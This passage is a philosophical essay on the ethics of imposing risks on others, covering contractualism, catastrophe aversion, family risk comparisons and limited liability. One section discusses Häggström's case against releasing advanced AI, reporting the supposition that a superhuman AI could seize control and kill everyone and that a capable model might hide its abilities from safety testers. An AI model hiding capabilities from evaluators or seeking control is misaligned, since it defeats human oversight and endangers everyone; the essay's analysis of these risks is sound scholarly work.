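Frick's argument about Ann works because the child who runs the risk also gets the benefit. A business can sometimes make the same argument about its customers. *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual* (Waisman 2014) recounts the calculation in a Ford report that came to light in litigation over fuel-tank fires in the Pinto, a small car. A safety device would have cost $11 a vehicle, or $137 million for 12.5 million vehicles. Ford valued preventing 180 deaths and 180 serious burns at only $49.5 million, using $200,000 for a life. The device removed a risk of death of about 1 in 70,000 per vehicle. At $10 million a life, that was worth more than $140 to the buyer, so almost any buyer should have wanted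 it for $11. When the same people pay for safety and benefit from it, we reach much the same answer whether we ask what each of them would want or add up the costs and benefits for everyone.

People differ in how much danger they will accept, but neighbours who share a power plant cannot each choose how safe it is, as drivers can when they buy a car. Suppose everyone in a town gets cheap electricity from a slightly dangerous plant, and most of them think it a good bargain. If the most nervous resident's attitude decides, she can stop it even if everyone else wants it. If the average attitude decides, she has to live with a bargain that she would reasonably have refused for herself. An ex ante contractualist needs a rule about which attitudes are reasonable before the theory can determine how much risk a business may impose.

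The residents near the plant are worse off than this nervous resident because they get nothing, so the owners cannot tell any of them that the plant was in her interest. Morgan-Knapp concludes that in cases like this ex ante contractualism allows a risky activity only if nobody can expect to lose from it. The plant fails this test, but it would pass if the owners paid each resident enough to make up for her risk. He recognises that the test gives a veto to everyone who can expect to lose, and that even he would lose more from a ban on all large-scale energy production than from gas drilling near his home.

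Frick's version of the test is more favorable to the owners because it requires satisfying the strongest individual claim, and the owners have claims too. If 1,000 people own the plant, closing it costs each of them $2 million a year. Running it exposes each resident to a risk valued at $100 in EPA's example.

| Number of owners | Each owner's yearly loss if the plant closes | Each resident's yearly loss if it runs | Who has more at stake |
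|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2 million | $100 | The owner |
| 1 million | $2,000 | $100 | The owner |
| 20 million | $100 | $100 | Neither |
| 100 million | $20 | $100 | The resident |

This is an awkward result for a theory meant to protect individuals. Comparing complaints one at a time stops many people with small claims from overriding one person with a large claim, but here the residents are the ones with small claims. Spreading the profit among more owners also weakens the case for the plant, because each owner gains less, whereas it strengthened the case in the utilitarian calculation. Adjusting for the owners' wealth may not change the result. With γ at 2, each of 1,000 owners who already spend $2 million a year gains the equivalent of only about $400, but that is still four times the resident's loss.

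A contractualist can reply that the strength of a complaint depends on more than how much a person stands to lose. A burglar loses income when the police arrest him, but this gives him no reasonable objection to laws against burglary. Similarly, if the owners are entitled to the $2 billion only if they are permitted to endanger the town, they cannot cite the loss of that money to show that they are permitted to do so. This seems the right reply, but it relies on a prior view about what people are entitled to do to each other, so comparing complaints no longer settles the matter by itself.

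The ex post view does not clearly help the residents either. On this view, Vaccine 2 is wrong because somebody is practically certain to die, but the plant will almost certainly kill nobody in any given year. A defender of the view could discount each resident's death by its probability, but that would turn the complaint back into the ex ante one. If she instead waits to see what happens, she cannot tell the owners beforehand whether they may open the plant.

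*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the eventual victims of risky but useful practices should receive reasonable compensation. Suppose paying a resident $100 a year is enough to justify the risk to her. If she then dies in an accident, the owners can say they already gave her everything the justification required. Steigleder defends a duty to support victims' families even where people accepted payment for a risk, but that duty would then need some other basis.

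### Precautions judged person by person

Waisman applies the person-by-person comparison to safety measures and leaves aside whether an activity should take place at all. In his example, a city of 5 million people is building a bridge and has to decide whether to buy safety nets for the 2,000 workers, none of whom live in the city. The nets would cost $10 million and reduce the expected number of fatal falls from two to one. If a life is valued at $5 million, the nets cost twice as much as the benefit they provide, so a city that followed the Hand formula and compared total costs with total benefits would not buy them.

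Waisman thinks many people would want the city to buy the nets anyway. The nets would cost each inhabitant $2 and cut each worker's risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A worker would rationally pay $2,500 for that reduction. Setting a higher value on a life, as an economist might suggest, would not remove the problem. It arises again at $20 million a life if the nets cost $40 million and 20 million people share the bill.

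His proposal, the *individualized feasibility principle*, requires a socially beneficial activity to keep spending on safety until further spending would either threaten the activity's long-term survival or burden each payer more than it would benefit each person at risk. The nets are well within both limits, since builders have used them for decades without going out of business.

The principle gives the plant's residents less protection than the Hand formula does. The backup cooling system described earlier costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of an accident, a reduction worth $50 to each resident. If 1,000 owners pay for it, each pays $30,000, so in money terms the principle does not require it. If the owners could spread the cost over more than 600,000 customers or shareholders, each would pay less than $50 and the principle would require it.

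But Waisman compares burdens on well-being, and a rich owner may hardly notice $30,000. Suppose each owner spends $4 million a year, including the profit from the plant. Under log utility, losing the $30,000 still burdens an owner about six times as much as the device helps a resident with average consumption. With γ at 2, the device helps the resident about seventeen times as much as the loss burdens the owner. A rule about reactor cooling should probably not depend on γ, which economists find hard to estimate.

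Waisman recommends the principle mainly for risks that fall on a small group while a much larger group shares the cost of safety. At the plant, a large group bears the risk and a much smaller one pays for safety. A regulator could require every precaution that passes either test, which would give the bridge workers their nets and the residents their cooling system. That still would not settle whether the plant should run, because the principle assumes that the activity is socially beneficial, and the owners' profit alone does not show this.

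### Ten separate deaths or a million at once

All these comparisons cover one resident at a time, so they leave out that an accident would kill everyone together. Another plant might be unable to explode but emit smoke that gives each of a million residents an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year. The smoke would kill ten people a year on average, and between 4 and 17 in about 97 years out of 100.

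Each resident's risk of death and the expected number of deaths are the same for both plants. But over 50 years the smoke will kill about 500 people, while the original plant has a 99.95 per cent chance of killing nobody. If each resident cares only about her own survival, an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer one plant to the other. An ex post contractualist may even object more to the smoke, because in any given year it has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of killing nobody.

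Many people would be more afraid of the plant that could destroy the town. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* begins with a similar contrast from Austria. A train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people and led to two days of national mourning. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, but few would call that a catastrophe. Under the usual formal definition, which Stefánsson traces to the decision theorist Ralph Keeney, if two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with more deaths at a lower probability is more catastrophic. By this definition, the original plant is far more catastrophic than the smoky one.

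Deaths that happen together can do damage that separate deaths do not. Stefánsson imagines a remote village with two doctors, Ann and Bob, who would be hard to replace. Losing one would be a tragedy, but losing both would leave the village without a doctor. Likewise, a town that loses ten people a year keeps its schools and hospitals, and the dead have neighbours who can look after their children. A contractualist can count some of this damage because it matters to the residents personally. For example, a woman who spent thirty years building a school has her own reason to care whether it continues after her death.

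It is harder to argue that the deaths themselves are worse merely because they happen at once. A person killed by smoke loses as much as one killed in an explosion. A regulator who gives disasters extra weight may also save fewer people, for example if she removes the risk of an accident instead of smoke that kills fifteen people a year. To change the original cost-benefit result, a million deaths at once would have to count as much as 20 million separate ones, because the owners' gain is twenty times the expected loss.

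Whether people see a set of deaths as one disaster can depend on how they describe it. Stefánsson considers a higher speed limit that causes 155 extra road deaths over four months. People might reasonably judge these deaths together because a single decision caused them. They could also judge the smoky plant's 500 deaths together, even though those happen over fifty years.

### Why equal risks can mean larger disasters

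People care about how evenly a risk is spread as well as how large it is. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* discusses projects such as power plants, where a small group often bears the risk while a different group gets the benefits. Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that the aims of equal risks and fewer catastrophes conflict, at least under his assumptions.

The simplest case has two people with independent risks of death, p + d and p − d. The expected number of deaths is 2p, whatever d is. The chance that both die is

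(p + d)(p − d) = p² − d²,

and the chance that neither dies is

(1 − p − d)(1 − p + d) = (1 − p)² − d².

The chance of exactly one death is the remainder, 2p(1 − p) + 2d². If a policy makes the two risks equal, d falls to zero. The chances of two deaths and of no deaths then each rise by d², and the chance of exactly one death falls by 2d². The figures for p = 0.3 and d = 0.2 are as follows.

| Risks of the two people | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
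|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Whether the change is an improvement depends on how bad a second death is compared with the first. If u(n) is the value of an outcome with n deaths, equalising the risks changes the expected value by

d² × [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)].

Someone who always prefers equal risks needs the bracket to be positive. She must think that going from one death to two is less bad than going from none to one, so she would rather take a gamble between no deaths and two deaths than accept one certain death. Someone averse to catastrophe thinks the opposite. If every death counts the same, the bracket is zero and the distribution of risk makes no difference.

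The conflict is most extreme in the case of the two doctors, Ann and Bob. One policy is certain to kill Ann and spare Bob. Another gives each of them an independent 50 per cent chance of dying, which is fairer to Ann but creates a 1 in 4 chance that the village will have no doctor.

Keeney's conclusion relies on judging outcomes only by the number of deaths. Suppose a coin toss decides which doctor dies, so Ann and Bob each have a 50 per cent risk and exactly one survives. A villager could prefer the coin toss to both other policies because it treats Ann and Bob alike and never kills both. But if only the number of deaths matters, the coin toss is no better than picking Ann, since each causes one death.

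*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports a survey that tested Keeney's ideas. The survey compared the certain death of one unidentified member of a population of N people with an independent 1 in N risk of death for each of them. The results suggested that most people were averse to catastrophe and did not have the preferences that Keeney associated with equity. But if the unidentified victim is equally likely to be anyone, each person's risk is 1 in N either way, so someone could choose the single certain death and still care a great deal about equal risks. Later research on people's attitudes contains more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

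### Risks that strike everyone together

Keeney's result also requires independent risks, and the residents' risks are not independent. They are perfectly *correlated*, which means that the accident strikes all the exposed people together or none of them. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, argue that the independence assumption limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes. For two people who each have a risk p, they express the chance that both die as

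p² + ρ × p(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their risks. If the risks are independent, ρ is 0 and the chance is p². If the two always live or die together, ρ is 1 and the chance rises to p.

Their examples show that the chance of disaster can be either smaller or larger when risks are more equal. The expected number of deaths is 0.75 in every row of the table.

| Risks of the two people | How the risks are related | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
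|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/4 | Independent | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| 3/8 and 3/8 | The two never die together | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 |
| 3/8 and 3/8 | The two always die together | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

Equalising the risks makes a disaster more likely if the risks stay independent or the correlation between them stays the same, but a large enough fall in correlation can make one less likely. A new technology can change both how equal the risks are and how correlated they are. Bernard and colleagues' example is a navigation system that makes good and bad drivers more equally safe, but has a software fault that could crash every car on the same day.

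Bernard and colleagues also prove that, whatever risk each person faces, the most catastrophic distribution of deaths is the one with the greatest possible correlation. The original plant has this distribution, so no other way of exposing each of a million people to a 1 in 100,000 risk would be more catastrophic. Keeney's result does not explain this, because it concerns making independent risks more equal, and the residents near both plants already face equal risks. The disasters covered by his result are also modest when there are many small, independent risks. Suppose ten particular people were sure to die of the smoke this year. Spreading their risk evenly over the town would be much fairer to them. It would replace exactly ten deaths with about ten, and the chance of more than 30 would be below 1 in 10 million.

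How a policy equalises risks matters much more when the risks are correlated. Suppose a country has two towns of a million people each and wants them to share the danger from the original plant equally. It could build the plant on a ship that spends half of each year beside each town. Or it could build a plant between the towns with half the yearly chance of an accident, but an accident there would kill everyone in both. Either way, each person's risk is 1 in 200,000 a year and the expected number of deaths is ten a year. But the worst accident would kill 1 million people with the ship and 2 million with the plant between the towns. A government that wants at least one town to survive therefore has a strong reason to prefer the ship, even though a resident who thinks only of her own survival has none.

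## The comparison with risks people take for their own families

A resident who objects to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death probably exposes her own children to risks of about that size for fairly small sums. The owners can ask why this is permissible for her but not for them. The owners' critics can offer another family example, in which hardly anyone would take the risk.

### A cheaper shop and a rising bridge

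Suppose a mother drives her children an extra ten miles to a supermarket where the same groceries cost $20 less. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, puts the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. Boursorama's *Le nombre de décès sur les routes américaines a baissé* (2026), a translated Reuters report, gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026. At either rate, ten miles of driving carry about a 1 in 10 million chance of a death. This is only a rough guide to the danger to her family, because the rate also counts pedestrians and people in other cars, and a full car has more people in it than the average one. If a life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is about $1, and nobody thinks worse of her for accepting it to save $20.

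A hundred such trips, or about two a week, add up to a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death each year, which is the risk the plant imposes on each resident. The owners can therefore say that living beside the plant is about as dangerous as shopping at the cheaper supermarket.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) gives the opposite example in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest family members when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that you would decline.

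The same arithmetic that justifies the shopping trip shows that the jump is not worth the risk. A 1 per cent chance of four deaths is an expected loss of $400,000, about the same as from 4 million miles of ordinary driving. In return, four people save five minutes each, a total gain of $10 if their time is worth $30 an hour.

| | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Gain | Who gets the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
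| Trip to the cheaper shop | 1 in 10 million | $1 | $20 | The family |
| Jump over the bridge | 1 in 100 | $400,000 | About $10 | Everyone in the taxi |
| The plant, each year | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $2 billion | The owners |

If the two drivers swapped probabilities, the verdicts would swap too. A jump with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all four people would have an expected cost of $4 and would be worth taking, at least if the passengers weren't easily frightened. A shopping trip with a 1 in 100 chance of a death would have an expected cost of $100,000 and save only $20. Häggström himself would not object to a manoeuvre whose chance of killing everyone was 1 in 10^30. The two examples are therefore compatible. Both allow people to accept a small chance of death for an ordinary benefit, depending on how small the chance is and how large the benefit.

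On that measure the plant looks like the shopping trip, since its gain is also twenty times its expected harm. Anyone who accepts the trip and rejects the plant has to find some other difference between them.

### Who gains and who may decide

The most obvious difference is that the mother's children share the savings. Suppose she takes her neighbour's son on every trip without asking his parents, and keeps the $20. A single trip would hardly bother them, but if she did it twice a week all year, they could reasonably be angry that she had exposed their son to the plant's level of risk to save herself money.

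Medical researchers have had to think carefully about this difference because some studies expose children, who cannot consent, to risk for the benefit of future patients. Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, reviews attempts to limit these risks by comparing them with risks that people already accept for children. One proposal uses the risks of a routine medical check-up. Binik objects that a check-up is meant to help the child who has it, so its risks are a poor guide to what a child may face for somebody else's sake. The same objection applies to the owners' comparison with the shopping trip.

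It does not show that private gain can never justify a risk to someone else, because the mother's driving also endangers people who get none of her $20. Cyclists accounted for 1,148 of the deaths on American roads in 2025, about 3 per cent of the total. Her trip therefore has roughly a 1 in 300 million chance of killing a cyclist, and most people accept that she may take it. But the plant's yearly risk to each resident is about 3,000 times the trip's risk to all cyclists combined, and most cyclists also benefit from the system of road use that the mother is part of.

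A parent also has authority to make decisions for her children, including decisions to expose them to some risks that do them no good. Binik discusses a proposal by Terrence Ackerman, who would let researchers expose a child to about as much risk as parents may appropriately impose for the child's moral education at home. His examples include washing the dishes and going along to the grocery store. Parents may also put the family's interests ahead of one child's, for instance by moving abroad for a job or making him wait for hours in an emergency room while a doctor treats his sister's broken bone.

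Binik doubts that family life can supply a usable limit for researchers. The law intervenes only when parents do something particularly bad, and researchers should not be allowed to do everything short of that. A limit based on what parents ought to do is also hard to use, because good parents disagree about it. James Mill made his son John Stuart learn Greek at three and Latin at eight. The son became one of the most influential philosophers of his time, but he blamed his training for a severe depression at twenty.

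Even if everyone agreed on what a mother may do, it would not follow that a company may do the same. She has authority over her children because she is responsible for them, and she has to use it with their interests in mind. A babysitter who took them across town to do her own shopping would need the mother's permission. The company's owners are not responsible for raising anyone in the town, and they did not choose the site for the residents' sake.

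Binik's own view is that researchers may expose children to the risks of daily life, because those risks are part of a reasonable trade-off between safety and the ability to pursue a meaningful life. This explains well why the mother may drive to the shop, to a swimming lesson or to see a grandparent. It does less to justify the owners' running the plant, since closing it would take nothing from the residents' lives.

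Comparisons with daily life also go wrong when daily life is already dangerous. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* points out that such a standard would seem to let researchers expose children in war zones to enormous risks for other people's benefit. South Africa's Medical Research Council avoids this by using the risks of daily life in a stable society. Likewise, the owners could not justify the plant's risk by building it in a town with terrible roads. The plant would add to the risk from driving, and the residents would have more reason than most to avoid further danger.

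The choice of comparison can also change the limit a great deal. To set a limit for trials that deliberately infect volunteers, David Resnik compared the risks that people accept in medical procedures, other activities and occupations, and arrived at a "1 percent standard". *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* finds his derivation rather opaque. An owner who may choose the comparison can justify almost any plant by picking a dangerous activity that some people accept, such as mountain climbing.

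### Known odds and bounded losses

The mother knows roughly how dangerous driving is. Americans drove more than 3 trillion miles in 2025, and 36,640 people died on the roads, so the estimate rests on extensive experience. Nobody has comparable experience of an accident that has never happened. If she heard that a bridge on her route might soon collapse, and no engineer could say how likely this was, she would probably go back to the more expensive shop. She would give up only $20, whereas the plant's owners would give up $2 billion.

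The harm from a shopping trip also has a limit. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) answers the objection that anyone who fears catastrophe should be too frightened to cross the road. Pedestrians look before they cross, so they are not taking the risk blindly. One pedestrian's fatal mistake also does not cause others to make it, and may even make them more careful. The paper calls it "an inappropriate ego trip" to equate risking one's own life with risking civilisation.

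An accident at the plant would destroy the town, but people elsewhere could still learn from it, whereas nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. The limit on the harm is therefore a strong reason not to compare crossing the road with extinction, and a weaker reason not to compare it with the plant. The limit does not fully explain when a risk is wrong, because the jump is indefensible even though the taxi crash would kill only four people.

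### Häggström's argument about advanced AI

Häggström uses the taxi to criticise companies developing artificial intelligence. In August 2025, he considered whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, should release a new model, GPT-5. He assumes that companies may eventually build an AI much more capable than people, and that its goals could lead it to take control of the world and possibly kill everyone. He puts the current risk of this "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", but accepts that others may disagree.

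He thinks three differences between the cases make Altman's duty of restraint even stronger than the driver's. The driver's passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for AI. The driver also asks his passengers first, but Altman has asked almost none of the 8 billion people whose lives are at stake. Finally, far more people could die from AI than in the driver's car.

The number of people at stake does not clearly support Häggström, because the possible benefit is larger too. The jump was absurd because each passenger would gain so little for the risk. If an AI gave every person in the world something worth $10,000, each would gain about 4,000 times as much as five minutes in a taxi. But at $10 million a life, a 1 per cent risk of death costs each person $100,000, so the gain would not be worth the risk. It would be worth it if the risk were 1 in 10,000, which costs each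 person only $1,000. Häggström's conclusion therefore depends mostly on his high estimate of the danger.

Häggström thinks that the companies have to show that the risk is small, and that their safety tests cannot show this. Testers can try only a fraction of the situations that a model will meet in use, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from them. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. A report on this judged it very unlikely but recommended further work. Häggström compares that report with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which found that the model was "probably" not yet able to reproduce itself and gather resources on its own. It also called for more research. In both cases the people in charge went ahead. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but those responsible did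 not know this when they ran the test.

A 1 in a million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He gives that number serious weight but will not condemn a release on that basis alone, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms. He also leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing, because he thinks the possible danger to everyone alive today makes that argument unnecessary.

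### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Häggström uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept. He borrows it from *Should GPT exist?*, which Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote in February 2023. Aaronson defined it as the greatest chance of an existential catastrophe that someone would accept so that we could all learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 per cent. He said that curiosity and wonder were a central part of why he wanted language models to exist, and he hoped that a later model might settle the Riemann hypothesis, find the quantum theory of gravity or explain consciousness.

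Häggström describes the parameter somewhat differently, as the level of extinction risk below which Aaronson would let AI development continue. He also gives a different reason for accepting that risk: many other dangers threaten humanity, and AI might save us from them. Aaronson did raise that hope in the same post, but he defined the parameter only in terms of the answers. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that the 2 per cent was the risk he would tolerate, not his estimate of it. He then estimated that the race to build generative AI had about a 2 per cent chance of playing a central part in humanity's extinction, and a similar or higher chance of playing a central part in saving it. He favoured going ahead with "extreme caution". His later post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses a book of the same title that warns of extinction. He wrote that its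 authors had seen further ahead than he had, and that the least he could do was update.

Both reasons involve a benefit to everyone, but one is a better justification than the other for endangering people. A 2 per cent risk of death for 8 billion people is 160 million expected deaths. If a life is valued at $10 million, the risk costs each person $200,000, which is more than many people would pay to learn the true theory of gravity. Faust also bargained only with his own soul. Aaronson's curiosity could justify taking the risk if he alone bore it, but it cannot make the bargain a good one for a farmer who has never heard of the Riemann hypothesis.

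The hope that AI will save lives is a better reason because almost everyone wants to survive. A father may be justified in endangering his injured daughter by driving too fast to get her to hospital, but not to save five minutes. If AI were more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it, developing it could similarly be in the interest of the people it endangers. Aaronson's estimates are too rough to show that it would be.

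Häggström warns against treating a risk like 2 per cent as acceptable for each new model. If it is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every rival company's models. As with the hundred plants, the risks accumulate, and after 35 releases at 2 per cent each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. A family would make the same mistake if it agreed to the taxi jump once, and then again whenever the bridge was up.

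### Executives with families of their own

The mother and the taxi driver would each be in the car if it crashed. This gives them a reason to be careful that the plant's owners lack, since the owners live elsewhere. If the danger is to everyone, the heads of AI companies face it too, so their defenders can argue that they would never run a serious risk of extinction, because they would be endangering their own children.

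This reply's weakness is clearest if the plant's owners move into the town. Suppose 1,000 owners each bring three relatives and each make $2 million a year from the plant. A 1 in 100,000 chance of death for a family of four is equivalent to a $400 loss, so every owner still comes out far ahead. By the same arithmetic, an owner would stay even if the yearly chance of an accident rose to 1 in 100, equivalent to a $400,000 loss for his family. The expected number of deaths among the original residents would then be 10,000 a year. He would have a financial reason to leave or close the plant only if the chance exceeded 1 in 20.

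The gap is even wider for a danger to all humanity. Suppose a product has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, the risk to the founder's family of four is an expected loss of $4,000, too little to deter him if he stands to gain $1 billion. But the expected toll among 8 billion people is 800,000 deaths. His family bears only one part in 2 billion of the expected harm, so private interest would lead even a founder who loves his family and calculates correctly to run far too much risk.

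A rich founder would put a higher price on his family's safety than the average person does. At $1 billion a life, he would need $400,000 to accept the risk, which is still small beside his gain. The utility functions in Jones's model suggest a limit to the risk he would take. If γ is 2 and he already spends $4 million a year, more money would help him so little that no sum would make up for much more than a 1 in 700 chance of death. So sharing the danger should deter him from a gamble like the taxi driver's, but it might not deter him from releasing a product with a 1 in 700 chance of killing everyone, which amounts to more than 11 million expected deaths.

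Some executives have gone ahead while describing much greater dangers. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023, and that Altman described the worst case that year as "lights out for all of us". If they meant this, money alone doesn't explain their conduct well, at least under that utility function. They could have other motives without being indifferent to their children. Häggström suggests several, including the belief that a rival would build the technology anyway, each company's belief that it is the safest one to do so, a macho confidence that "we can handle it", and ordinary commercial pressure. An executive might also expect AI to give his family much longer lives, which in Jones's model makes far higher risks acceptable.

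AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, explains how people who care about humanity's survival could still endanger it. In one example, a person deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it threatens humanity. She values humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as her career. The risk therefore matters less to her than losing a tenth of her career, and cancelling the project would be a bigger loss to her than that.

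Ordinary customers can reason the same way. In another of Grace's examples, a person can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. He believes that relying on such systems gradually takes power from humanity, but his own case makes very little difference, and he will not spend thousands of dollars to avoid it. Grace adds that the harm may come decades after the decision, and that people usually care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. A delay also weakens the protection that shared danger is supposed to give, because a sixty-year-old executive may expect to die before the catastrophe, though his children may live to see it.

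Many parents would find these sums offensive and say that no one prices their children this way. Few would probably accept $4,000 from a stranger for a 1 in 10,000 chance that their whole family dies. Yet parents accept similar risks when nobody presents them as an offer. A family that moves to a distant suburb for a cheaper house and drives an extra 8,000 miles a year will create about the same expected number of deaths over five years, although some of those killed would be people outside its car.

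A founder might still refuse to trade his children's safety for any amount of money. If he applied that rule strictly, he could never drive them anywhere. He might apply it only to risks that seemed serious and not count 1 in 10,000 as one of them, particularly if he trusted his own engineers. For the danger to his family to outweigh a $1 billion gain at those odds, he would have to value each of their lives at more than $2.5 trillion. An executive who keeps his family near a dangerous plant gives the neighbours some evidence that he believes it is safe. But he may believe that because he wants to, and even if his estimate is right, he has not shown that the risk is worthwhile for families who do not share his income.

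The comparison with families can show that accepting a small risk of death for money is not always wrong, and that the size of the risk and the amount people get for it both matter. This is enough to rebut a critic who condemns the plant merely because its owners weigh money against lives. It does not show that the owners have a parent's authority or that their profit benefits the town. The mother saves $20 for each dollar of expected harm. The plant costs each resident $100 a year in expected harm, so the owners would have to pay each resident $2,000 a year to offer the same bargain, which would take the whole $2 billion.

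## Who pays when the loss exceeds what the firm owns

The calculations so far treated the plant's owners as bearing the full expected harm of $100 million a year. In practice they would bear hardly any of it. An accident would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life, but victims' relatives could collect only the firm's $5 billion in assets. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident each year, the firm's expected liability is $50,000 a year, or 0.05 per cent of the expected harm.

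The owners would also lose the plant's future income. If the right to earn $2 billion a year is worth $40 billion, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing it adds $400,000 a year to their expected loss. They still bear less than half of 1 per cent of the expected harm. If the yearly chance of an accident rose to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year, five times the profit, and society would be better off without the plant. But the owners' expected loss would be only about $45 million a year, so they would keep it running.

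### Limited liability and the judgment-proof firm

*Limited liability* is the rule that shareholders can lose what they put into a company but do not have to pay its debts from their other wealth. Without it, somebody who bought a single share in the plant could lose her house. Simkovic, in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, calls the rule a "double-edged sword". It may make investors more willing to take risks and so help the economy grow, but many people think it also encourages excessive risk-taking and shifts losses to the public.

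Abolishing limited liability would achieve little here. If 1,000 owners each had $100 million of other wealth and the victims' relatives could take all of it, they would collect $105 billion, about 1 per cent of the loss. The owners would still be *judgment-proof*, meaning that they own too little to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly as he would a $30,000 one. Similarly, a utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear station that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million.

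Judgment-proof firms take up dangerous activities too readily, and they also take too little care. In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × L,

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that care, and L is the loss. A firm that looks only at its own expected costs, and whose assets y are smaller than L, minimises

x + p(x) × y.

The backup cooling system described earlier costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of an accident. It prevents $50 million of expected harm but saves the firm only $25,000 in expected liability, so the firm will not buy it.

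A firm's incentive to take care depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell finds that negligence gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive, because proper care removes the liability instead of only making it less likely. The firm would need assets of $6 trillion under strict liability, or $3 trillion under negligence, for the cooling system to be worth buying, so neither rule would persuade a firm with $5 billion. Negligence also has a drawback, because a careful firm pays nothing for harm that still occurs and so has no reason under the rule to consider whether the plant should run at all.

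The firm also has no financial reason to make an accident smaller if the damages would still exceed what it owns. At $10 million a life, 500 deaths would use up its entire $5 billion. Moving to a site where an accident would kill a thousand people instead of a million would therefore not reduce what it pays in damages.

### Why rare deaths attract less care

The smoky plant described earlier kills about ten people a year, the same expected number as the original plant. If courts could trace the deaths to the smoke, its owners would pay about $100 million a year, which they could easily afford. They would therefore spend up to $50 million a year on a filter that halved the deaths. The owners of the original plant would spend at most $225,000 to halve the chance of an accident, even counting the income they would lose in one, although this would save as many lives in expectation.

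Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, argue that differences of this kind are common. Deaths from the smoke are predictable because we know fairly accurately how many there will be, while deaths from an accident are unpredictable because there will most likely be none. They think people usually take less care to prevent unpredictable deaths, partly because decision-makers have rational incentives to act as if the probability were lower than it is. Common methods of estimating low probabilities also tend to underestimate them. If a hundred plants run for 50 years, there is a 95 per cent chance that none has an accident, and anyone who relied on that accident-free record would put the risk at zero.

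Governments may neglect such risks too. A minister who holds office for four years has only a 1 in 25,000 chance of facing an accident at the plant, but voters may notice the cost of a safety rule at once. Lipsitch and colleagues point out that deaths which look unpredictable to one firm may become predictable when a government adds up many firms' decisions. Adding them up works well for thousands of workshops that might each kill a few people, but less well for the plant, since even a hundred such plants would probably kill nobody in a minister's lifetime.

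They find no ethical reason to protect people less when their deaths are unpredictable, and call the result a market failure that regulation or compulsory insurance may need to correct. People who think a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate deaths would also object to this gap in protection, because they would want more care taken at the original plant.

### Keeping the gains and passing on the losses

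The people who run a firm may have even less to lose than its owners. Taleb and Sandis (2013) observe in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* that bankers and corporate managers get bonuses for good results but do not pay "reverse bonuses" for bad ones. By their figures, American shareholders lost up to $2 trillion compared with holding cash or Treasury bills between 2000 and 2010, while managers received more than $400 billion.

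They also show mathematically why such a manager would prefer rare, enormous losses to small, frequent ones. Suppose she receives a share γ of each year's gain until the first bad year, when she loses her job. If F is the chance of a good year and G the average gain in one, her expected pay over a long enough career is

γ × G × F / (1 − F).

The size of a loss does not affect the expected pay of a manager who gets a tenth of the gains and whose career ends at the first loss. She might choose between two strategies. The first gains $20 million in nine years out of ten and loses $20 million in the tenth, an average gain of $16 million a year. The second gains $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and loses $2 billion in the other, an average loss of about $10 million a year. Over a career of at most 30 years, she can expect to earn about $17 million from the first strategy and $26 million from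 the second. The second will probably also look safer to her employer, because it has a 74 per cent chance of producing no loss in 30 years.

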